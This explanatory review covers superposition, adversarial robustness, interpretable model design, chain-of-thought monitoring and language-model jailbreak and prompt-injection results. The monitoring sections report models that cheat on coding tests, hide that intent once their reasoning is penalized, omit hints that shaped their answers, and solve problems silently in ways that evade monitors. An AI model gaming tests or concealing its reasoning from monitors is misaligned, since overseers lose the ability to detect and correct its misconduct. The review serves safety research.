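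Gorton and Lewis take this as a sign of less superposition and say they can't think of another explanation. But a network's activations could also become easier to reconstruct because they contain less detail. Suppose one network stores 50 features and another stores 500, each with all its features at right angles. An autoencoder limited to a few active features may well reconstruct the first network's activations better, though neither network uses superposition. This alternative is plausible because robust networks seem to discard faint patterns.

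They also found that a multi-step attack raised the average number of active autoencoder features in an ordinary network's last stage from 126 to 351. One would expect this increase if attacks work by activating many overlapping features, but it could also occur because the autoencoder was not trained on activations like these and needed more features to represent them.

Stevinson and colleagues controlled superposition more directly, but only at the end of the network. They trained vision transformers on CIFAR-10 with a narrow layer just before the output. The overlap in the table is the average absolute cosine between the directions of different classes. The match is the correlation between an attack's actual and predicted effects on classes other than the source and target, where the predictions are based on the overlaps. The attack budget was 2/255.

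| Width of the narrow layer | Overlap | Match | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.61 | 0.89 | 57.6% | 11.5% |
| 3 | 0.43 | 0.81 | 78.2% | 12.9% |
| 5 | 0.23 | 0.59 | 87.5% | 13.4% |
| 10 | 0.12 | 0.16 | 89.1% | 13.8% |

Overlaps therefore help predict how an attack affects the various classes. But reducing the overlap by four fifths raised robust accuracy by only 2.3 points, so superposition in the last layer wasn't the main reason these networks were fragile. Earlier layers may also use superposition, or the attacks may exploit something else. Stevinson and colleagues use the same figures to argue that vulnerability isn't just a result of lower capacity, since accuracy on blurred and otherwise corrupted images rose along with clean accuracy. They conclude only that superposition is sufficient for adversarial vulnerability, not that it is necessary.

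The clearest conflicting evidence comes from Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*. They estimate a layer's effective number of features as

F = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

where pᵢ is feature i's share of the total activation in a sparse autoencoder. Four equally active features give F = 4. If one feature has 97% of the activation and three others have 1% each, F is about 1.2. Dividing F by the number of neurons gives their measure of superposition, which correlated at 0.94 with the reference values in toy networks.

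Adversarial training doesn't always lower F, which suggests that robustness doesn't always require less superposition. In small networks, F as much as doubled on two-class problems but fell by up to 60% on ten-class problems. Wider networks were more likely to gain features. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, F fell by up to half in the early layers and rose up to fourfold in the deep ones. Bereska and colleagues suggest that networks add features that help them resist attacks when they have spare capacity, and have to drop some features when they don't.

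This might reconcile their results with those of Gorton and Lewis, whose ResNet18s had to distinguish 1,000 ImageNet classes rather than ten and so had less spare capacity. The two groups also measured different things. F rises when activation is spread more evenly over the autoencoder's features, even if the network's own features don't overlap more. A network could also become robust in some other way while its superposition increased, so the result doesn't rule out superposition as a cause of vulnerability.

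### A matched test in a language model

In *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way*, Elimadi (2026) ran a similar comparison on GPT-2 Small, a language model with 124 million parameters. Elimadi continued training seven copies of the model on the same billion tokens, one normally and six adversarially. The attacks changed the vectors that represent the tokens rather than the words themselves. In the main comparison, an attack raised the loss of the normally trained copy by 1.64 and that of an adversarially trained copy by 0.36.

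The robust copy was somewhat simpler inside. A sparse autoencoder reconstructed its activations with 2.65% less error than the normal copy's. On a task where the model must work out which of two people receives something, 1,196 autoencoder features were active in the robust copy and 1,612 in the normal one. Both copies got over 99% of these prompts right.

Elimadi then looked for the circuit, or set of connections, that accounts for this behaviour. The method keeps the most important connections and replaces the signals on the rest with signals from a prompt where the names are swapped. A circuit is 90% faithful if it preserves 90% of the effect that swapping the names has on the model's preference for the right name. The table shows how many of the model's 32,491 connections were needed. The counts are approximate because Elimadi tested only certain circuit sizes.

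| Required faithfulness | Normal copy | Robust copy |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 512 | 1,000 |
| 85% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 90% | 4,000 | 1,000 |
| 95% | 16,000 | 2,000 |

A nearly complete account of the behaviour would require studying far fewer connections in the robust copy than in the normal one. For a rough account, the normal copy was as easy to study or easier. The advantage at 90% and 95% also appeared in the other robust copies and with a second set of training text. This result covers only one behaviour in one small model, but it is better evidence about mechanistic interpretability than natural-looking gradients are, because it concerns the parts of the network that produce the behaviour.

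The robust copy also did worse on a second task, completing a date range with a year later than the starting year. It scored 0.44, compared with 0.67 for the normal copy, and scores fell steadily as robustness increased across the seven copies. So robustness and one form of interpretability rose while performance on this task fell, as the superposition account would predict. But the experiment doesn't show that reduced superposition caused the drop, which could have come from adversarial training itself.

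### Fragile patterns and fragile storage

In their non-robust features hypothesis, Ilyas and colleagues attribute vulnerability to predictive patterns in the data that a small change can reverse. Stevinson and colleagues attribute it to superposition instead. They argue that a feature's robustness depends on how the network stores it, so the same feature could be robust in one network and fragile in another.

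Either the data or compressing features into fewer dimensions can make a model fragile without the other. In Tsipras and colleagues' toy task, a linear classifier is fragile even though it reads its inputs directly, without compressing them. In Stevinson and colleagues' task, a network with enough dimensions resists the attacks, so the data alone don't make it fragile, but a narrower network on the same task is vulnerable.

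Real networks may well both rely on faint patterns and store features that overlap, and these two problems could reinforce each other. Faint patterns give a network more features to store, which makes overlap more likely. Overlap gives an attacker more ways to affect each output. Gorton and Lewis use superposition to explain why networks can learn from images whose labels match only an adversarial perturbation. They suggest that the perturbations contain combinations of features that are also useful on ordinary images.

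Superposition might also explain attacks that fool only one network, which Nakkiran called bugs. Networks trained on the same data may arrange their features differently, and an attack on one arrangement will usually fail on another. When Stevinson and colleagues used independent evidence, attacks failed to transfer in 95% of cases. But an attack will transfer if the data push networks towards the same arrangement, so transfer alone doesn't show that the attack exploits a fragile pattern in the data.

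### What would removing superposition cost?

Gorton and Lewis argue that if superposition is the main cause of adversarial examples, there is a "fundamental and unavoidable trade-off", because a robust network would have to give up the extra capacity that superposition provides. But a developer who can use a larger network could avoid this trade-off. A network with 100 features in 20 dimensions could avoid overlaps by dropping 80 features, or keep all 100 by widening the layer to 100 dimensions. The conflict would then come from limited resources rather than from the task.

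The resources might be considerable, since making every layer five times as wide gives about 25 times as many weights between layers. Larger models may also find more features worth storing, which is why Stevinson and colleagues expect superposition to persist in them. If a developer kept the size fixed instead, the network would probably lose the features it needed least often. Its average benchmark score might hardly change, even as its knowledge of obscure subjects got worse.

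There is some evidence that reducing the overlap between features needn't reduce performance. *Superposition Without Interference?* (2026) reports fine-tuning a language model so that its activations were sparse combinations of nearly orthogonal features, without losing performance on the fine-tuning task. But one task may need far fewer features than a general-purpose model does. Nearly orthogonal features also don't necessarily protect a model from attack. In 5,000 dimensions, 10,000 evenly spread features would typically overlap by only about 0.01, but if an attacker could change each feature by 0.05, the effects could add up to shift a readout by about 5.

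To test the account in a large model, researchers would need to change superposition directly, rather than make the model robust and then check whether superposition has changed. They could train several models on the same data, varying how strongly training discourages features from overlapping. They would then match the models on clean performance and attack each one with methods designed for it. If less overlap didn't make the models more robust, superposition would be at most a minor cause of their vulnerability. If it did, repeating the experiment at several widths would show whether the loss of capability shrinks as models get larger.

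Researchers already have some of the tools to test whether reducing superposition makes models less fragile. *Superposition Without Interference?* raises the question of whether more orthogonal features would reduce adversarial vulnerability, and its training method could help answer it. Bereska and colleagues suggest using activation functions designed to discourage superposition. Elhage and colleagues predicted less superposition in mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each input, but Shi and colleagues found no direct test of that prediction. Another natural choice would be language models with mostly zero weights, which some researchers train to make circuits easier to read.

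## Must an interpretable model perform worse?

Requiring a model to be interpretable can reduce its accuracy, by an amount that depends on the task. A large network can represent any short list of rules, along with many patterns that no short list could express. Limiting a developer to short lists therefore can't raise the best achievable accuracy and may lower it. The loss is often close to zero for tables of named quantities, but it is usually larger for images and language.

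### Simple models for tabular data

In tabular data, each row is a case and each column is a named quantity, such as a patient's age or blood pressure. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that if the columns are meaningful, simple models often predict about as well as neural networks or combinations of hundreds of decision trees. The simple models include short rule lists and logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum into a probability.

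One of Rudin's main examples is COMPAS, a commercial tool that some US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Its formula is secret. *The accuracy, fairness, and limits of predicting recidivism* (Dressel and Farid, 2018) compared how well COMPAS and other models predicted whether defendants would reoffend within two years, using the records of 7,214 defendants in Florida.

| Model | Inputs | Accuracy |
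|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | Questionnaire and criminal record | 65.4% |
| Support vector machine with a curved boundary | Seven | 65.2% |
| Logistic regression | Seven | 66.6% |
| Logistic regression | Age and number of previous convictions | 66.8% |

A judge could work out the two-input model's prediction by hand. Rudin also describes a rule list about as accurate as COMPAS. The list predicts a new arrest for men aged 18 to 20, people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and anyone with more than three.

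All four models in the table are wrong about a third of the time. The simple ones may do about as well as the others because these records contain too little information for any model to do much better.

### Why near-ties favour simple models

The Rashomon set is the set of models that predict almost as well as the best one. *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (Semenova, Rudin and Parr, 2022) argues that if this set is large, it probably contains a simple model.

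Suppose a fraction r of all the models under consideration are nearly as accurate as the best, and m of the models are simple. If the simple models were a random sample, the chance that at least one of them was nearly as accurate as the best would be

1 − (1 − r)^m

With 5,000 simple models, the chance that at least one is nearly as accurate as the best model is 99.3% if one model in a thousand is that accurate, but only 4.9% if one in 100,000 is. Such models tend to be more common when outcomes are noisy, because subtle patterns then add little accuracy. Whether someone reoffends depends on many things that aren't in a criminal record, so many models are likely to predict it nearly as well as the best one.

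However, simple models aren't really a random sample, and some tasks have no simple solution. In Prach and Lampert's task, an arbitrary rule assigns a label to each of 4.2 million combinations of features. Almost every such rule takes about 4.2 million bits to write down, so a short model can't reproduce it. If "interpretable" means short enough for a person to read, accuracy and interpretability conflict fundamentally in this task.

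Even when a good simple model exists, finding it can take a lot of computation and expert knowledge. Rudin argues that the effort is worthwhile for high-stakes decisions. A readable model also helps developers notice errors in their data, and correcting those can make the next model more accurate.

### Why images and language are harder

A single pixel has almost no meaning on its own, unlike a column in a table. A weighted sum of pixel values is as simple as the logistic regressions above, but it classifies only about 40% of CIFAR-10 photographs correctly, while the best networks exceed 99%. A network has to learn useful features before it can combine them, and most of what people can't interpret is in those features. Near-ties between models are also less helpful here because the labels of clear photographs contain little noise, so a model that misses subtle patterns is less accurate than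 one that learns them.

For images, Rudin suggests a network that compares parts of a picture with typical parts of training pictures, such as the head of a particular bird. A person can look at the matched parts and judge whether the comparison makes sense. But an ordinary network still computes the similarity scores, so a person can follow only the last stage of the decision.

### Concept bottlenecks

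Concept bottleneck models, which first score an input on human-named concepts and then compute the answer from those scores, have the same limit. They can also lose accuracy because, as *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026) explains, the bottleneck may discard information that the task needs but the list of concepts doesn't cover. If two species of gull differ only in leg colour and the list omits it, the model can do no better than guess between them.

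Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) compared bottleneck models with ordinary networks in *Concept Bottleneck Models*. On photographs of 200 bird species, a bottleneck model using 112 concepts, such as wing colour, reached about 80% accuracy, and an ordinary network reached 82.5%. In grading arthritis from knee X-rays, the bottleneck model's typical error was slightly smaller than the ordinary network's (0.42 grades against 0.44). Doctors grade arthritis from a few known signs, which the concepts described, so the bottleneck discarded little useful information.

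The 80% accuracy came from training both stages together, and it may overstate how well the named concepts alone predict a species. When Koh and colleagues trained the stages separately, accuracy was about 76%. A concept score is a number such as 0.73, and joint training can make its exact value carry information unrelated to the concept's name. Mahinpei and colleagues (2021) call this leakage. It raises accuracy but makes the explanation less faithful, because a score labelled "red wing" no longer measures only how red the wing is.

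Some newer designs represent each concept with several numbers to capture different shades of meaning. Others add an unlabelled channel and train it to exclude anything that the named concepts already cover. Madsen and colleagues build the bottleneck into a language model during pretraining, when the model first learns from large amounts of text. They argue that pretraining shapes a model's features from the start, while fine-tuning only rearranges them. Their method needs training text with concept labels and adds a loss that ties each concept score to its label.

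*Scaling Interpretable Transformers with Parity Bottleneck Layers* (2026) avoids choosing concepts in advance. Its bottleneck uses a fixed mathematical code instead of a large learned dictionary of features, because a dictionary in every layer would take too much memory. The resulting model, about the size of GPT-2, still performs somewhat worse than an ordinary one, a difference the paper calls "a modest interpretability tax".

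### Transformers with mostly zero weights

Another approach is to train a network with few enough connections to trace. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained language models on Python code. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero, leaving about one weight in 1,000 nonzero in their sparsest models. A neuron with so few connections can't easily spread a concept across many parts of the network, which should reduce superposition.

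They tested the models on 20 small tasks, such as choosing whether to close a piece of text with a single or double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that could do it, replacing the activity of every other part with its average value. At the same pretraining loss, circuits in the sparse model were about 16 times smaller than in an ordinary, dense model.

The quotation-mark circuit has only nine connections. One neuron responds to any opening quotation mark, and another has a positive activation for double marks and a negative one for single marks. An attention head, the component that moves information between positions in the text, uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second's to the position where the quotation must close.

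In a circuit that tracks nested lists, the model averages an "open bracket" signal over all the preceding text. Gao and colleagues predicted from this that a very long list would dilute the signal and make the model close a nested list with too few brackets. The model made this error, and so did dense models of similar ability. Understanding the circuit helped the researchers find the weakness but didn't remove it. A correct prediction about new inputs is also good evidence that an explanation is faithful.

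The circuits still need careful checking. *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* points out that similar search methods have found subnetworks that perform well in networks with random weights, so a search can produce a circuit that the original model didn't use. Gao and colleagues partly addressed this problem by deleting the circuits and leaving everything else, which severely reduced performance. The deleted parts therefore matter to the task, but they might work differently inside the full model than they do alone. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their test of faithfulness is imperfect.

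### What the sparsity costs

In a model with a fixed total number of weights, setting more of them to zero makes the circuits smaller and the predictions worse. Gao and colleagues got both smaller circuits and better predictions by widening the network while keeping the number of nonzero weights the same. A wider network has more positions for those weights and fewer of them per neuron. The trade-off at a fixed size is therefore at least partly due to limited resources.

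Those resources are large, since a sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as a dense model of similar ability. Much of this is because computer chips are built to multiply full blocks of numbers and gain little from zeros scattered through them. Better software could help, but Gao and colleagues doubt that models of this kind will ever be as efficient as dense ones. They also had trouble keeping circuits readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, while GPT-3, released in 2020, had 175 billion weights. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a November 2026 review, reports that both the size limit and the extra computation remain problems.

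More training data doesn't remove the conflict either. Gao and colleagues found that training for longer improved the models' predictions but generally made the circuits larger.

Small circuits can still contain parts that nobody understands. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, tested single weights:

1. Set one weight to zero and find the places in a text where the model's predictions change most.
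2. Ask a language model to write a short rule describing those places.
3. On new text, restore the weight only where the rule applies, and check whether this recovers most of the lost performance.
4. Restore it only where the rule doesn't apply, and check that this recovers little.

About 15% of the nonzero weights in Gao and colleagues' model passed reliably. In the fairest comparison, between two models of the same design that Drori built in 2026, 9.6% of nonzero weights passed in the sparse model and 1.5% in the dense one. Sparsity helps considerably, but most of the sparse model's nonzero weights have no short description. Drori's sparse model has a dense output stage, which sacrifices less capability than making the whole model sparse, according to Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim.

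Limiting how many neurons are active at once may make a model interpretable with less loss of performance. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained small language models on simple children's stories. Their main model had 8,192 neurons in each of its five wide layers but let only eight of them be active for each token. To score a neuron, they had a language model describe the text that activated it, then use the description to predict whether other passages would activate it too. The predictions were right 86.6% of the time, compared with 60.5% for a dense model with the same validation loss and 50% for guessing.

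The sparse model needed eight times as many neurons as the dense one to reach that loss. Across 35 models, Korznikov and colleagues fitted the formula

loss = 1.696 × M^(−0.038) × K^(−0.015)

where M is the width of the layers relative to the rest of the network and K is the number of active neurons. Reducing K from 64 to 8 at a fixed width raises the predicted loss by about 3%, and making the layers 2.3 times as wide cancels the increase. This is encouraging, but the stories use a limited vocabulary and simple plots. A general-purpose model has to store far more, and the formula might not hold for it.

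### Explaining an ordinary model afterwards

Developers can avoid these drawbacks by training an ordinary model and studying it afterwards. The model keeps all of its capability because nothing about it changes. But the explanation is then separate from the model and can be wrong. Rudin objects that a fully faithful explanation of a complicated model would be as complicated as the model, so any simpler explanation must leave something out. An explanation that matches a model's answers 90% of the time is wrong about the other 10%, and a user may not know which cases those are.

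Sparse autoencoders can miss much of what a model uses to make predictions. Leo Gao and other OpenAI researchers measured this in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) by replacing some of GPT-4's activations with an autoencoder's reconstruction of them. Even with 16 million features, GPT-4's predictions became about as poor as those of a model trained with a tenth of the computation. The original GPT-4 lost no capability, since developers don't have to use the reconstruction, but they would lose a lot if they ran only the part that the autoencoder had captured.

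Korznikov and colleagues could also check whether such tools recover the right features, because the neurons in their sparse model are known and mostly readable. The direction of each real neuron had an average cosine similarity of only 0.47 with its closest match in a sparse autoencoder, and 0.71 with its closest match in a transcoder, which learns to imitate how a layer turns inputs into outputs. Both scores were well below 1, a perfect match, even though they had given each tool the correct number of features and the correct number of active ones.

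Gao and Rajaram's group tried a method between the two approaches. They trained a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with "bridges" that translate each model's activations into the other's. They found the sparse model's signal for double quotation marks, changed it to the signal for single ones, and translated the change back to the dense model. The dense model then became much more likely to write single quotation marks. The effect was weaker in a second test on a different task. The group suggests using bridges to study a narrow but important behaviour, such as deception, because explaining everything a leading model does would take too many resources.

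### Written reasoning as an explanation

Language models can offer another kind of explanation. Many write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before answering a hard question. People or a monitoring model can read these steps for signs of mistakes or misconduct. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) calls this a "new and fragile opportunity" for AI safety.

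The text can be informative because a model sometimes needs it to complete a calculation. An ordinary transformer passes information through a fixed number of layers to produce each token, and a later layer can't send its result back to an earlier one. If each step of a calculation depends on the step before and takes at least one layer, a model with 100 layers can't complete 200 steps before producing a token. But it can write down an intermediate result, read it back as input and continue from there, using the text as working memory. A monitor that reads this text therefore sees part of the computation, rather than an explanation made up afterwards.

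This argument applies only to problems too long for the model to solve internally, and a harmful action may take very little thought. It also doesn't guarantee that the text is complete or that its words have their usual meaning. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues gave models questions with a hint about the answer and looked at cases where the hint had changed their answers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. A model doesn't need to write anything down to follow a hint, so its written reasoning can easily omit the real cause of its answer.

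### Training the reasoning to look good

If a monitor finds misconduct in a model's written reasoning, a developer might want to train the model not to produce such reasoning. Baker and colleagues (2025) tested this at OpenAI in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*. The model they studied was learning to program and sometimes cheated by making the tests pass without solving the problem. For two common kinds of cheating, a monitor that read the model's reasoning caught 95% of cases, while one that saw only its actions caught 60%.

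They then penalized the model during training whenever the monitor found cheating in its reasoning. With enough of this training, the model still cheated often, but its written reasoning no longer showed an intention to cheat.

Suppose, for example, that cheating always passes the tests, honest work passes 30% of the time, passing earns a reward of 1, and the monitor deducts 1 when it detects cheating. Cheating openly then earns 0, honest work earns 0.3 on average, and cheating with nothing suspicious in the text earns 1. The penalty is meant to make the model honest, but it leaves hidden cheating with the highest reward. A better monitor would reduce this problem, but training would still favour any misconduct it missed.

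Baker and colleagues therefore recommend against putting strong training pressure on a model's reasoning, even though it might improve the model's behavior in the short term. They use the term "monitorability tax" for the benefits a developer gives up by following this advice.

Indirect pressure could have a similar effect. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) notes that length limits encourage a model to write less reasoning. Rewards based only on the final answer could also lead a model to avoid lines of reasoning that tend to end in low-scoring answers. But in two large training runs, reinforcement learning (training by reward) didn't noticeably reduce monitorability, and it improved monitorability in the early stages.

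### A smaller model that reasons for longer

OpenAI measured monitorability with 13 evaluations in 24 test environments. Some changed a model's situation, for instance by adding a hint, and checked whether a monitor could tell from the model's reasoning why its answer had changed. Others used problems with only a few possible solution methods and checked whether the monitor could identify the method used. The rest checked whether the monitor could predict a property of the result, such as cheating. The score is the share of real cases the monitor catches multiplied by the share of other cases it correctly clears. A monitor that catches 90% of real cases and clears 90% of the others scores 0.81, while one that flags everything scores 0.

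Models that reasoned for longer were generally easier to monitor, and reading their reasoning worked much better than looking only at their actions and answers. But the results varied by subject, and monitorability was very low in one test of whether models tell users what they want to hear.

To study model size, OpenAI trained a family of models whose pretraining computation varied by a factor of about 100. It then compared models with similar scores on science, mathematics and programming tests. A smaller model that reasoned for longer was often about as capable as a larger one that reasoned briefly, and it was easier to monitor.

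Using a smaller model that reasons for longer takes extra computation. The computation needed to generate a token is roughly proportional to a model's size, so a model a tenth as large that writes 30 times as many tokens uses about three times as much. A developer could instead use that extra computation to let the large model reason for longer, which would make it slightly more capable than the small one but harder to monitor. OpenAI also uses the term monitorability tax for this extra computation. Its comparison leaves out the longer wait for an answer, which could matter more than computation in some products. OpenAI also trained each model only once, and the medium-sized one didn't fit the trend, so the relationship with size is uncertain.

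Asking follow-up questions adds less overhead, because developers can limit it to doubtful cases. OpenAI asked models questions such as whether they had used a hint, then gave the monitor the models' new reasoning and answers. This improved monitoring, especially when the original reasoning was short. Giving the monitor only the new answers helped less.

### Models that need less written reasoning

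A model that can solve harder problems internally needs to write down less of its reasoning. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, tests new models for this ability before their release. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reported that several properties that make models monitorable are weakening. The accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than the institute expected.

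The clearest figure comes from 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, which says that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved, without written working, mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for earlier models was about six minutes. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* gives a similar estimate, probably 15 to 40 minutes, from a wider range of tasks. The same group had forecast, from data up to April 2026, that models would pass seven minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade.

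AISI also found that recent models were better than earlier ones at following instructions about what to include in their reasoning, although they struggled over tens of thousands of words. Greater control makes the reasoning weaker evidence, because a monitor relies on it being a by-product of solving the problem. The tests used explicit instructions, so they don't show how often models would shape their reasoning in normal use.

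OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) examined where these changes come from. Models that predicted text better after pretraining, and models with certain changes in architecture, could do more without written reasoning. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models could increase models' control over their reasoning. OpenAI concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more intelligent. Its 2025 results on reinforcement learning were more optimistic, but that study tested how well monitors worked, while the 2026 study measured two abilities that could make monitoring harder.

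Some architectures use recurrent depth, which means they run the same layers several times before producing a token. This lets a model complete more steps in a row without writing anything. *Astra is hard to monitor* discusses OpenAI's use of this technique and concludes that monitoring Astra's reasoning is substantially less effective than it was for Sol, another OpenAI model.

This is a real conflict between capability and one form of interpretability, but the task doesn't make it unavoidable. A model that can solve a problem internally can still write out the steps, and the text may still be accurate. But the model no longer needs the steps to reach the answer, so that reason to expect them is gone. According to the news report, AISI still finds monitoring useful but sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself. Developers can slow it by choosing architectures that depend more on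 written reasoning, or by using smaller models that reason for longer, if they accept slower or more expensive answers.

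## Do more capable language models resist adversarial inputs better?

More capable language models are somewhat harder to attack on average, but how a developer trains a model matters much more. In 2026, OpenAI released a model that was far more resistant to attack than its predecessor, although its abilities had hardly changed.

### What counts as an attack on a language model

An attack on an image classifier changes pixels within a budget ε and succeeds if the classifier outputs the wrong label. Attacks on language models are usually text, and they succeed if the model breaks a rule. In a jailbreak, a user gets help that the developer wants the model to refuse. In a prompt injection, someone gets the model to follow instructions that conflict with those of its developer or user. The injection is indirect if the instructions are in material the model reads during a task, such as a web page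 or an email.

Researchers have no agreed way to measure how different two texts are. Counting changed words doesn't work, because changing one word can reverse the meaning of a request and rewriting it completely can leave the meaning intact. Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) explain in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* that adversarial training requires knowing which changes an attacker may make. Developers can judge whether a particular text breaks a rule, but they can't search in advance through every text that would break it, so they train against known attacks while attackers look for new ones.

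Most studies report an attack success rate, which depends heavily on how many attempts the attacker gets. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* describes a test by the security firm Gray Swan in which strong attacks on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. If every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance, at least one of 100 would succeed over 99% of the time. The actual rate was much lower, so the model apparently resists some attacks consistently and is much weaker against others.

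### Model size

In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) tested models with 7.6 million to 14 billion parameters, mostly on classification tasks such as recognising spam. They attacked only examples that a model already got right, so ordinary mistakes by weaker models didn't count as failures.

Among models without safety training, larger ones resisted attacks better on some tasks but not on others. On film reviews, attacks succeeded almost every time against the smallest model in one family and less than 20% of the time against the largest. On the spam task, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to attack than one with 124 million. Size made no clear difference when the task was to compare the lengths of two words.

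Adversarial training had a much more reliable effect. On several tasks, five rounds of it cut attack success from over 90% to under 20%. Larger models needed fewer rounds but more total computation, because each round took more. They also resisted attacks better when the attack text appeared in a slightly different part of the input than in training, but attacks succeeded against models of every size when the position changed more.

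Attackers kept an advantage at all the sizes tested. When a developer doubled the computation spent on adversarial training, an attacker could restore the old success rate by less than doubling theirs. In the fitted trends,

attack computation ∝ (training computation)^s, with s below 1

If s were 0.5, making attacks require ten times as much compute would take 100 times as much adversarial training. Larger models started from a better position, and Howe and colleagues think defenders could eventually gain the advantage if that trend continues. Their largest models were small for the time, so this is a long extrapolation.

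### Longer reasoning

Zaremba's group at OpenAI let o1-preview and o1-mini reason for longer before answering, without training them against the attacks. On tasks with a clear right answer, such as arithmetic with misleading text inserted, the attacks' success rate usually fell towards zero. Longer reasoning takes more computation, but it also improves ordinary performance, so this method adds robustness without reducing capability. With longer reasoning, a version of o1 that accepts images generally became more accurate on both adversarially altered photographs and the originals.

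The group also had 40 people try to make o1-preview break its content rules. They needed an average of 11.0 attempts per success at the lowest of five reasoning levels and 22.6 at the highest. They needed about 16 at each of the three levels in between, so the improvement wasn't steady.

Reasoning was much less helpful against requests for harmful information when the attacker could reword them freely. A reworded question may have a legitimate use, so answering it may not break any rule, even if it is scored as a successful attack. Zaremba and colleagues attribute these successes to this mismatch between the model's rules and the scoring system. More reasoning can help a model apply a rule but can't resolve ambiguity in the rule itself.

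The benefit also depends on what the attacker can see. Wu and Xiang (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, found that longer reasoning protected smaller open models too, but consistently made them less robust if attackers had access to the reasoning. This is a problem for interpretability, because a monitor also needs to read the reasoning. A developer can show the reasoning to a monitor and hide it from users, but then outsiders can't check the reasoning.

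*Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) reports that extra reasoning helps models most when they are already robust. Its explanation is that a model can apply its instructions to an attacked input only if the input's components resemble something in its training data. With a smaller attack budget, which keeps inputs closer to that data, less robust models benefited too.

### Public competitions

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a competition held in March and April 2025, in which almost 2,000 people made 1.8 million attempts to get 22 models to break the rules of simulated jobs, such as shopping assistant. More than 60,000 attempts succeeded. The paper reports "limited correlation" between a model's robustness and its size, capability or reasoning.

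More capable models tended to be less vulnerable, with capability measured by GPQA, a set of hard science questions. But there were large exceptions. o3-mini and o4-mini were about equally capable but differed substantially in robustness. GPT-4.5 was about ten times as large as GPT-4o but not proportionally harder to attack. Turning on reasoning made Claude 3.7 Sonnet slightly more robust, and longer reasoning hardly helped o3-mini.

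*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a later competition that Gray Swan ran with several AI companies, the UK AI Security Institute and CAISI, an AI centre at NIST. In most scenarios, an attack succeeded only if the model took a harmful action and gave no sign of it in its final message to the user. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

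Across the 13 models, the correlation between GPQA score and attack success was −0.31. With so few models, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.7 to +0.3, so the result is compatible with capability helping a lot or not at all. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both scored around 85% on GPQA, but attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time against Gemini and 4.8% against Kimi. Among the Claude 4.5 models, the success rate fell from 1.3% for Haiku, the smallest, to 1.0% for Sonnet and 0.5% for Opus. Dziemian and colleagues conclude that a model's family and training recipe matter more than its raw capability.

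Low attack success rates in a competition may partly reflect the limits of the human attackers. According to OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026), an automated attacker called GPT-Red broke GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios in a replica of Gray Swan's test, while human attackers succeeded in 13%.

### Models released in 2026

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) provides the best evidence for separating the effects of training from those of capability. It also covers two cheaper models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. The tests below left out the filters OpenAI uses in its products.

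| Model | High-risk biology jailbreaks resisted | Severe violence jailbreaks resisted | Cybersecurity jailbreaks resisted | Harmless biology requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 11.5% | 38.0% | 57.0% | 8.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 5.8% | 48.3% | 59.0% | 1.1% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 73.8% | 89.3% | 87.5% | 4.2% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 85.8% | 90.5% | 79.8% | 3.6% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 97.3% | 98.3% | 91.5% | 2.2% |

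GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna were far more resistant to adversarial inputs than GPT-5.6 Sol, but greater capability can't explain the improvement. OpenAI found GPT-6 Sol's cybersecurity abilities comparable to GPT-5.6 Sol's, and Luna did worse than GPT-5.6 Sol on all four tests of one set of biology skills. Astra, the most capable of the three GPT-6 models, was also the most resistant. But Luna was more resistant than GPT-6 Sol on cybersecurity, and OpenAI warns that some of Luna's higher scores may come from refusing more requests of every kind.

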